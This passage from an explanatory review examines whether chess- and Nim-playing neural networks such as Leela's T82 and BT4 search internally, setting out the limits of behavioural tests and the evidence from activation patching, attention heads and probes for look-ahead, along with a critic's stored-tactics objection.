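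If D* is zero, a certificate asserts the claim with probability at most α even when the claim is true, and more trials do not help. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. At an error level of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.1 means at least 30 trials and a D* of 0.001 means at least 3,000. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose cost approaches this limit as α shrinks, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

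In the Nim example, the claim is that a program searches, and the only permitted action is to show it a position and record its move. The table plays the same moves as minimax without searching, so every term in the sum is zero when θ′ is the table. This one rival is enough to make D* zero, because a certificate has to hold against every mechanism that would make the claim false.

He and colleagues built two small networks for which they could calculate everything exactly. The first is recurrent and has four units, each of which reads the other three. A unit should be on when an odd number of its inputs are on, and the four units get this right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly with a probability of about 0.697. In both, the input is the state of the first unit. The output appears two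 steps later, in the first unit of the recurrent network and the third unit of the chain.

The outputs match because both networks transmit the input with the same overall fidelity. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output by three routes and each of the other starting values by two. Pairs of routes cancel, so only the input still affects the output, and the noise of all four units reduces its fidelity to 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. The chain copies the input twice, each time with a fidelity of about 0.394, and 0.394 × 0.394 is also about 0.155. In both networks, the output therefore equals the input about 57.8% of the time.

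The claim concerned integrated information, which measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would be lost by cutting it into parts. This measure is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Input-output trials at the two-step delay give no evidence about which network is which, however many a tester runs. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four trials.

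The match holds only at that delay. After one step, the probability of a given output can differ by as much as 0.477 between the recurrent network's first unit and the chain's second. After three steps, it can differ by up to 0.074 between the recurrent network's first unit and the chain's fourth. At these other delays, a tester can tell the two networks apart by their behaviour, but He and colleagues prove that for any chosen delay, some feed-forward network matches a given recurrent network at that delay.

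Trained networks can also behave identically but differ inside. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a binary sequence had contained an odd number of 1s so far, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of chosen units with activations from another sequence to see which units carried the answer. In ten networks, the smallest set that changed the output as expected more than 90% of the time had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

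None of these experiments measured search, so the 17 trials are not an estimate of how many a search detector would need. To apply D* to search, researchers would first have to define search as a quantity they can compute from a network's mechanism. Even internal access would not guarantee success. With one of four units unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical one-step recordings.

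### How far can exact imitation go?

A lookup table is practical only when there are few possible inputs. Block considers this objection to his conversation machine and puts the number of hour-long conversations at 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair reply because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. But someone studying a trained network wants to know what that network does, and a table too large to exist is not a serious rival explanation.

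*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a conversation a lookup table could cover. At 200 words per minute and about 5 bits per word, speech carries 16.7 bits per second, so each additional second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A memory that filled the universe and stored one bit in every cube 1.6 × 10^−35 metres across could cover 37 seconds of conversation. Most of that memory would be too far away for a signal to return in time, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A memory one mile in radius that stored a terabit per cubic centimetre would cover less than 6 seconds.

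An imitator can also use a short procedure instead of a table. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque considers a person who must add twenty ten-digit numbers without having learned arithmetic. A book listing every answer would need 10^200 entries, and a book with only 10^20 of them would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing the answer to a random question. But a pamphlet with the sums of single digits and four short procedures for carrying is enough to produce every answer. Levesque argues that anyone who follows the pamphlet is really adding.

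The Nim rule is also much smaller than the table it replaces. For a game that starts with ten piles of five objects, the table covers about 60 million positions, while the rule only has to combine ten short binary numbers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same distinction for conversation. It accepts that a lookup table needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, but treats the claim that every other program would need them too as a separate one.

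Discarding impossible tables shortens the list of rivals θ′, which can raise D* above zero. Behaviour could then be used to certify that a program is not a table, but not that the program searches, as long as a compact rule remained on the list.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n-by-n chessboard takes time that grows exponentially with n, so no fast rule like Nim's can play perfectly on boards of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary 8-by-8 board, though, and it limits fast searching programs just as much as fast rules. It also concerns perfect play, whereas a network trained on Stockfish only has to copy what Stockfish chooses in 50 milliseconds. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out exact imitation of Stockfish without search, though that looks out of reach in practice.

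Real imitators instead match their planners on a distribution, meaning they agree on a certain share of the positions drawn from some source. If they disagree on a fraction ε of those positions, a tester needs about 3/ε random positions for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, or about 300 if they disagree on 1%. For the small chess transformer, which often differs from Stockfish, a handful is enough. But a disagreement only shows that the two programs are different. Two copies of Stockfish with different time limits also disagree, even though both search.

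### More time, deeper problems and changed rules

A tester can learn more than that two programs differ by changing conditions that should affect a planner and an imitator differently. The simplest change is to allow more computing time. A minimax program that searches only two moves ahead in Nim cannot reach the end of the game from heaps of 3, 4 and 5. With more time it can search further and find the winning move, while a table still gives its original answer.

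If a program plays better when given more computation, it must be using that computation, which rules out a plain table, but it need not be searching. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues gave six extra steps solved more levels, and it may have used those steps to compare plans, carry information across the board, or refine a single plan. An imitator could also appear to benefit from more computation without using any. If it were trained on a planner's moves at several time limits, with the limit as one of its inputs, it would play better whenever the tester announced a longer limit, although it did no more work. To detect this, a tester would have to vary the computation actually available as well as the stated limit.

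A lack of improvement with more time is also hard to interpret. A minimax program that has already solved Nim gains nothing from extra time, and a network that searches within a fixed number of layers cannot use it. The bare chess transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so testers cannot use this test on it.

Deeper problems are harder to handle with stored answers. An early objection to Block's machine was that a test of unannounced length would eventually run past the end of its table. Block accepted that the machine must have an upper limit but pointed out that people have one too. Planners do as well, since every real engine runs out of time at some depth.

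Nim shows why success on deep problems does not prove search. With piles of 300, 400 and 500, a game can last 1,200 moves and there are about 60 million positions. But the exclusive-or rule immediately gives a winning move, which is to reduce the pile of 300 to 100. Success on a set of problems would be strong evidence of search only if testers could show that no such shortcut exists for them, and nobody has shown this for chess puzzles.

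Failure on deep problems does not distinguish a planner from its imitator either. Chessformer misses many more mates in five than mates in one. A shallow search inside the network would produce this kind of decline, but so would stored patterns that covered long mates less well than short ones. A sudden drop at a particular depth would also be ambiguous. A search that stops after four moves should miss whatever happens on the fifth, but a network trained on that search's outputs would learn to miss it too.

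The remaining option is to change the rules. In one variant of Nim, the player who takes the last object loses. A minimax program can play this variant correctly once it has a new score for the empty position. The old table now gives a losing move in 36 of its 119 positions, even though a winning one is available. With piles of 1, 1 and 2, for example, the table's move is to take the whole pile of 2, but the right move is to take one object from it, leaving three piles of 1. In the other 83 positions, including 3, 4 and 5, the rule change doesn't affect the best move, so the choice of test position matters a great deal.

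The exclusive-or program fails in the same 36 positions, but one more instruction fixes it: when a move would leave only piles of 1, leave an odd number of them. Other variants have similar formulas. For example, if players may take at most three objects at a time, the program first replaces each pile with its remainder after division by four. A program that handles new rules is therefore more general than a table, but it may use a formula for each variant and never search.

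This test also requires a way to tell the program the new rules. The chess transformer has no input for them, so testers can change only what its board description can express, such as the starting position or the set of pieces. Mészáros and colleagues tested their network on two such variants, Chess960 and Horde, where it did worse against Stockfish than in standard chess. This suggests that the network depended on familiar positions, but does not show that it lacked search. A planner that scores positions with a learned value network can also fail on unfamiliar boards, because it may examine the right moves but score the resulting positions wrongly.

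## What has been found inside a chess network that plays without outer search?

Moves alone can't show whether a network searches, so researchers have examined activations too. They have studied T82, one of Leela's policy networks, most closely. Jenner and colleagues ran it without tree search, so each move came from a single forward pass. They found look-ahead in hard puzzles, and later studies have found some signs that the network also considers more than one line of play.

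### One token per square

T82 has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Like Chessformer, it gives each of the 64 squares its own token. It keeps separate activations for each square, so researchers can examine what it stores there after a particular layer.

Attention heads move information between squares. T82 has 24 heads in each layer, or 360 in all. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each weight determines how much information moves from the first square to the second.

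At the end of the pass, the network scores each possible move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that T82 might also keep information about *later* moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

T82 normally receives a history of eight positions. Altering a whole history consistently would have been difficult, so the researchers first fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone. The fine-tuned version played as well as the original.

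### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that call for looking ahead, since a network may do so only in those positions. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply.

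The researchers used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters to remove puzzles that simple patterns might solve. They dropped any puzzle in which this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line. They also required T82 to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if T82 failed a puzzle they would not know which line to look for inside it. The tiny network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because if the opponent had several good replies, there would be no single third move to look for.

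About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Many of them involve a sacrifice. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved.

### Patching one square at a time

In one of these puzzles, White can force checkmate in two moves. White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), checking the black king on h8. Black has to capture the knight with the pawn on h7, because the white queen guards the king's only escape square. The capture takes the pawn off the h column, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

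Jenner and colleagues made a "corrupted" copy of each position, with a small change that spoils the winning move. In this puzzle the change is on h6, between h4 and the black king, so a piece there blocks the rook's check. They then used a technique called activation patching: they ran T82 on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If T82 then gives the winning move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information that the network needed.

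In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as it was the only square where the two inputs differed. In the last layers, patching g6 did, as the knight lands there and the network reads off the score for the knight move from that square. Both results follow from the network's design. In the middle layers, however, patching h4 had the largest effect, and that is where the rook lands two moves later.

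The test depends on a well-chosen corruption, since a large change to the board would affect activations everywhere. For each puzzle, the researchers' program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square, which typically gave a few hundred candidates. It kept those that cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% while barely changing the tiny network's output for that move. It also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often created a different winning move. Of the rest, it picked the change that least affected the tiny network's move probabilities. The corruption therefore alters something in the position that strongly affects T82's choice of move but has little effect on the tiny network's.

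The researchers measured effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a move with probability p. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

The comparison used whichever of the other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the corrupted square and the one where the first move lands. These maxima averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it picks the strongest of 61 squares separately for every puzzle.

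The square the opponent's reply moves to was not as important, and neither were the squares that pieces leave. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may not matter much because it is usually obvious in these puzzles.

### Heads that carry information between moves

If the network uses what it stores on h4 to choose a move to g6, something has to carry the information from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest.

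In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million the network computes for each position, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

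The position of L12H12 also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square is important until about layer 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

Other heads seem to compute which moves a piece could make from a given square. Their attention closely follows the legal moves of one type of piece. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by looking at examples. They reasoned that if T82 computes the consequences of a future rook move, it should use the rook heads to compute what a rook would attack from its new square.

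To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that makes the move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, since otherwise there might be few consequences to examine. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or the same heads at a random square, made little difference.

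This effect appears in many more puzzles than the L12H12 effect, but it is less specific to look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues note that the piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler functions too.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts where the third move will land. Its form copies the way L12H12 computes its attention weights. Given the first move's landing square t, the probe scores every square y by

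score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c,

where h(y) is the list of 768 activations on square y, U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will come from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes on an untrained copy reached 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing randomly among 64 squares.

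A probe shows only that the information is present. In *38.3*, a December 2024 episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made T82 play worse, but so did other changes to the activations. The team also had no result where they used the probe to change T82's move, as Taufeeque and colleagues had done with their Sokoban network. The case for look-ahead therefore rests mainly on the patching and attention experiments, where the researchers intervened on the network and compared the effects with those of similar interventions elsewhere.

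### What the experiments leave open

The effects are large on average, but Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show none, even after the filtering. He thought he could explain many of these cases but accepted that this might not convince readers.

The effects are also generally weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles the result for L12H12 reverses, with the single weight mattering less than the other 4,095 together. The main reported numbers therefore depend partly on how many sacrifices the dataset contains.

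The experiments also don't cover ordinary positions. In the interview, Jenner guessed that T82 always looks ahead to some extent, but that looking ahead has little influence when simpler heuristics already give the right move. He had no experiment to support this.

Jenner and colleagues also did not identify the algorithm. T82 might start from an attractive checkmate and work out how to prepare it, or it might consider several first moves and examine what follows from each. Only the second would be search, and the paper did not test for it. The researchers did informally examine a few puzzles in which two different first moves lead to mate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when they disrupted one of the moves, but not when they disrupted both. A network that takes the better of two options would behave this way, but the team did not test this systematically.

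### Longer lines and second candidates

Cruz used the same fine-tuned network to study longer lines and alternative moves, and reports that T82 processes information up to seven moves ahead. Each move is one player's turn, so the seventh move is the fourth by the player who moves first.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the square where the fifth move lands had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. For the seventh move, Cruz used about 2,200 puzzles and less strict filters. Patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a randomly initialized network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what T82 can look ahead to, but the fifth move is a safer figure to quote, and only for some types of puzzle.

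The attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere. If the same pattern occurs two turns later in the line, the head can carry information back from the fifth move's square instead of the third's. L12H12 is also more active in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, does more in other lines. In some types of puzzle, no single head stands out.

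Cruz interprets the reuse of L12H12 at different depths as a sign of a general mechanism, but says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The same objection applies to Jenner and colleagues' work.

For the test of alternative moves, Cruz needed positions where T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in both lines at least 70%. Neither the first nor the third moves of the two lines could share squares. Out of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these and several other conditions.

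Call the two lines A and B. Patching the square where B's third move lands often made T82 more likely to choose A's first move, and patching the square for A's third move often made it more likely to choose B's first move. This suggests that T82 holds information about a later move in both lines, and that this information affects which first move it picks. If that information amounts to an evaluation of where each line leads, T82 is searching. The result doesn't show that T82 compares the two lines inside its layers, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that makes B less attractive automatically favours A.

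This is the most direct published evidence of search in the network, but there isn't much of it. Cruz shows results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects are smaller than in the experiments with one line. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, T82 also had a noticeable preference for one of the two first moves from the start, which makes the effects harder to interpret.

### Finding the right line and playing another move

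T82 solves all of these puzzles except some of those with two candidate moves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on puzzles that T82 gets wrong. They first worked out which move T82 would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles that otherwise met the same filtering criteria, T82 would have chosen the winning move if it had stopped at an intermediate layer, but it chose a different move in its final output.

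T82 still showed signs of look-ahead on puzzles it failed to solve. The third move's landing square was unusually important in the middle and late layers. Setting the single L12H12 weight to zero again lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. But T82 tended to choose a quieter move over the winning one, which was usually a sacrifice. Shifting its activations away from a preference for safe play led it to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

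So a wrong move does not show that a network failed to look ahead. This is another problem for behavioural tests that treat failure on deep puzzles as a sign that a network does not plan.

The same study contains evidence against the idea that T82 chooses its moves by search. The researchers used the network's own value head to evaluate the positions after the winning move and after the move T82 preferred. In 97% of these puzzles, the value head gave the winning move a higher chance of victory. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared the results would almost always have picked the right move. In these puzzles, at least, a single pass through the policy network does not match even a one-move search.

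### Separate pathways in a newer network

BT4 is a newer Leela transformer that is stronger than T82. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested it on puzzles with a single forward pass per move. It solved 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five.

Jenner and colleagues had to guess where T82 stores future moves. Lin and colleagues instead trained a substitute for each part of BT4 that breaks the part's computation into thousands of simpler units called features. Only 30 features of each kind are active on a square at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as "a knight can reach this square". To explain a move, the researchers removed each active feature in turn and kept those whose removal most changed the move's probability. They then linked the features that influenced one another into what they call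 a reasoning pathway.

One of their examples is the knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway for that move includes features for the h7 pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. Other features carry the information about the rook back to g6. This closely matches what Jenner and colleagues found using a different method and network, although it is only one position.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most probable moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one.

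| Positions compared | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| All positions | 7.05% |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% |
| Top two moves within 20 percentage points | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means that the two moves share about 13 of their 100 features. Features also affected other features in the same pathway much more than those in the rival pathway. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing an earlier feature changed later ones by 67.1% on average within a pathway and by 1.8% between pathways.

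Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. A network that searches over candidates might well look like this inside, but so might one that stores a large collection of rules. BT4 scores each move from the two squares it involves, so moves between different squares should have largely separate pathways whether or not the network works out their consequences. The researchers studied only BT4 and did not compare it with a network known not to search. Their substitutes reproduce BT4 only approximately, although they account for more than 60% of the variation in each part's output.

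In their main case study, BT4 misses a checkmate in one, giving the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the mate, the mating move's probability rose to 90.6%. A search that checked the position after each legal move would have found the mate with or without that pawn. BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, so such errors are rare, but they show that irrelevant features can outweigh a decisive consequence one move away.

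### The ChessBench transformer remains untested

Nobody appears to have published the same tests on Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, even though its weights are public. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead or search, but this is still a conjecture. Sandmann and colleagues say only that their findings may extend to it.

Parts of the method should carry over, because the transformer also has a token for each square. It predicts win percentages instead of move probabilities, but this may not be a problem, since Jenner and colleagues got broadly similar patching and attention results when they measured T82's predicted chance of winning.

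It is less clear where to look for future moves in the ChessBench transformer. T82 scores a move from the squares it involves, so Jenner and colleagues expected to find information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. The ChessBench transformer receives the candidate move as an extra token, so it may store this information elsewhere. Monroe and colleagues point out that it treats the squares as positions along a single line. This weakens attention between opposite corners of the board, even though a bishop can travel from one to the other. Attention heads that follow piece movements might therefore look different or be harder to find. If researchers copied the T82 tests exactly and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the transformer does not look ahead.

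A positive result for look-ahead in T82 is probably correct, and a positive result for search might be. A positive result for either in the ChessBench transformer is not yet evidence for or against the detector. A positive result for a learned optimizer is even harder to judge, because none of these studies tested for an explicitly represented objective.

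## Could stored patterns explain the signs of look-ahead?

T82's activations contain information about a later move, and the network plays worse when researchers disturb that information. Jenner and colleagues took this as evidence of look-ahead, though Jenner told Filan that it is hard to rule out other explanations of the patching results. In 2024, a pseudonymous critic proposed that the network may instead have learned a huge number of tactics, each several moves long, and may recognize them without calculating anything.

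### Tactics stored with their exceptions

The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how this could work. Early in training, the network might learn a rough rule that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h column. At first it would favor the sacrifice too often. Further training would add exceptions for positions where the sacrifice fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to land.

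A rule like this must check h4 and h6 before it recommends a move to g6. Patching h4 would therefore make the knight move less likely, some attention head would have to bring information from h4 to g6, and a probe could learn to predict the rook move. All of this would happen even if the network never computed the position after the sacrifice.

A look-ahead procedure would instead combine parts that work in any position. It would predict a likely move, work out the resulting position, repeat this a few times and evaluate the outcome. If no training game had featured a bishop blocking this particular mate, the stored rule would not account for the block, but the procedure could still find it because it would include the rules for how bishops move.

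Stored rules also need much more training data, since every tactic requires its own examples and exceptions. This is hardly an objection in chess, where Ruoss and colleagues had 15.3 billion scored moves and Leela's developers can generate as many self-play games as they can pay for.

Jenner replied that rules can be more or less general. A network that has learned that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4 might apply this to h3, to the whole h column, to any rook mate, to mates by other pieces, or even to attacks that trap a queen. Each step makes the rule more like an algorithm. The line between a rule and an algorithm is partly a matter of definition, but researchers can measure how far T82's rules generalize.

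The existing evidence is mixed. Cruz reported that L12H12 is reused at different depths, which suggests some generality. But two heads in layer 11 matter more when all three moves land on the same square, and no single head has a strong effect when the opponent replies on a different square from the player's first move. Such dependence on where the opponent replies would be less surprising in a collection of specialized rules than in a general procedure for following a line of play.

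A simpler objection is that a later move may be easy to guess from the board once the first move is known. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this on an image generator trained to draw its next move on a chessboard. Probes on the generator's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. The test excluded squares that earlier moves had used, so a probe could not succeed just by finding the mark the generator had drawn. The generator had therefore computed something about later moves that a simple probe could not get from the board, but that information could come from stored tactics as well as from calculation.

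### A test on composed problems

The critic also ran an experiment using both of Leela's outputs. If the policy head chooses a sacrifice because the network has found the mate, the value head should give a high chance of winning. If the sacrifice is only a good guess, the value head may not.

The critic collected 193,704 test problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. People invent such problems, often to make the solution hard to guess, so the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. After removing problems with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic had 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the hard part is finding the *fastest* mate, which Leela's training does not reward. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

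Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. This is impressive, since a random choice among 30 legal moves would succeed about 3% of the time. But three other results looked unlike calculation:

- The network did not find deeper mates harder. It solved them somewhat more often than short ones.
- Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved and 30% on those it missed, and hardly changed with depth.
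- When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance fell to nearly zero, even in problems where the network had chosen the winning move.

The result on depth is the weakest of these. The critic suggested that short problems may have more surprising first moves, because the composer has few later moves in which to be clever. If so, the less surprising first moves of long problems would offset some of the difficulty added by depth. The test also scored only the first move, so a long solution gave the network no extra chances to go wrong. On ordinary puzzles, Chessformer and BT4 both do worse on long mates than on short ones.

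The result on material is harder to explain away. A player who had seen a forced mate would not care about being down a queen. In those problems, at least, the network seems to have picked the right move without recognizing that the move wins.

However, this is evidence of guessing, which differs from recognizing a stored tactic. A network that had stored the knight sacrifice with all its exceptions would classify the sacrifice as winning, and its value head could output a high chance of winning without any calculation. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the critic's explanation, stored tactics, from look-ahead, although it can distinguish informed choices from lucky ones.

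### Was the network only guessing?

Jenner accepted that the network was often guessing on these problems. He thought many of the positions were too hard for it to understand, and that it found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. His team had used a weaker network to filter out such cases.

Jenner predicted that the weaker network would often give the right first move a substantial probability on the composed problems. He expected Leela to be less confident than on his team's puzzles and to often go wrong later in the line. He also expected patching to have smaller effects. He offered to check all this if the critic shared the problems, but the exchange ended without a test.

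The critic had also considered using a weaker network as a filter, but expected the objection that removing everything a small transformer can solve leaves problems that transformers are bad at. If a larger transformer also did badly on them, that would prove little. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a network does *not* calculate. It matters less for Jenner, who wanted to find positions where T82 succeeds and simple heuristics fail.

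In a 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues added figures that support Jenner's reply. On similarly filtered puzzles, the value head's average estimate of the chance of winning was 63.0% for the 23,601 that T82 solves and 21.6% for the 8,648 where it finds the winning move in an intermediate layer but chooses another. That 41-point gap is much larger than the 10-point gap on composed mates. When a lucky guess is unlikely, solving the puzzle does seem to go with recognizing a better position.

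Part of the gap is automatic, though, because a good value head estimates how the game will go if the network plays its own preferred moves. Its estimate should therefore rise when the policy head favours a winning move. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by averaging the value head's estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. On the failed puzzles, this average gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The two heads also share all 15 layers, so the value head's estimate is not independent evidence about the moves the policy head favours.

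The failed puzzles also weaken the critic's argument from low estimates. T82 shows the usual signs of look-ahead on most of them, while its value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win. So a low estimate does not show that these signs are missing.

Jenner and the critic disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Both thought T82 uses most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepted that the results would also fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. But he rejected the critic's claim to have ruled out a substantial role for calculation, because the composed problems are as unusual a sample as his own puzzles.

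### Right answers that the last layers discard

In some puzzles, T82 finds the winning move and then drops it, so even if the network does look ahead, the result may not determine its move.

In one example, a queen capture on c8 forces mate. If the network had stopped after layer 5, it would have given this move a probability of 73%. After layer 13, the next to last, the probability was still 54%, but in the final output it was 29%, and a different queen capture had 64%. The value head gave Black an 82% chance of winning before the move, but after the capture on c8 it gave the player who made the capture a 100% chance.

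Sandmann and colleagues traced much of this reversal to a single step. Each layer first moves information between squares through its attention heads and then processes each square separately. In 63.4% of the discarded solutions, the winning move still ranked first after the attention step of the last layer, so only the final processing step displaced it.

Some of these intermediate answers may not come from look-ahead. In 98.3% of the puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves. A weak but aggressive player would find many of these moves by accident. In the example, the network already favoured the winning capture in layer 5, long before L12H12 could carry back any information from a later move.

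The researchers tested this by cutting the one attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after layer 13. This cut moved the winning move out of first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. When they also cut the matching weight in another head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information may also travel by other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles, the tests did not show that the right answer depended on look-ahead.

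To find out why the network drops these answers, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change the terms in an old, hand-written Stockfish evaluation. Later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. They then worked out which change in the activations would most reduce the weight on threats, and applied it after layer 13. T82's score on 10,000 ordinary puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same change recovered 71.7% of the discarded solutions. Random changes of the same size did not produce similar gains.

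The change also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the 71.7% figure does not mean that it simply uncovered answers the network had already worked out. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so making the network bolder should help whether or not it has calculated anything. The researchers anticipated this objection and compared 31 evaluation terms. Three of the four safety-related terms improved the puzzle score by more than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. A general bias toward forcing moves therefore explains some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

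Caution is also useful in most positions. The last layer of T82 discards some brilliant moves but adds about 600 Elo points. In a tournament between versions of the network that stop at different layers, the version that stops after layer 13 was rated 1670 and the full network was rated 2268.

Miłosz and colleagues cite these discarded solutions to support their argument against visit counts as a training target. The revised paper points to another cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every puzzle and found that the resulting training target would have put, on average, 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Had these positions come up in training, the target would have taught the network to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference for cautious moves that works well in the positions it had seen.

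### Present does not mean decisive

Sandmann and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the answer and a learned preference that overrides it. Stored patterns would produce much the same results. One pattern could favour the sacrifice and several others safety, and the network could add up their contributions. It would then reject the sacrifice because the patterns favouring safety had more combined weight, with no algorithm for a preference to override.

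Either way, researchers who find a mechanism still have to show how often it decides the move. Patching can show that information about a later move affects a probability, but the effect may be too small to change which move ranks first. Researchers can measure this by removing the mechanism and counting how often the chosen move changes, as Sandmann and colleagues did for the favourite move after layer 13. They would need to test ordinary positions as well as puzzles, since T82 may rely on look-ahead much less in a typical game.

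Search, as defined here, includes choosing moves based on the result of the evaluation. Even if a detector correctly identifies a part of the network that compares lines of play, its users could be wrong to conclude that the network chooses its moves that way.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest experiment would be to repeat the patching tests on the composed problems. If the effects were small, as Jenner predicted, the network was probably guessing there, and we could learn little from the critic's results about how it plays when it isn't guessing. If the effects were as large as they were on his team's puzzles, the signs of look-ahead would appear even where the network fails to recognize a win, which would make them weaker evidence of calculation.

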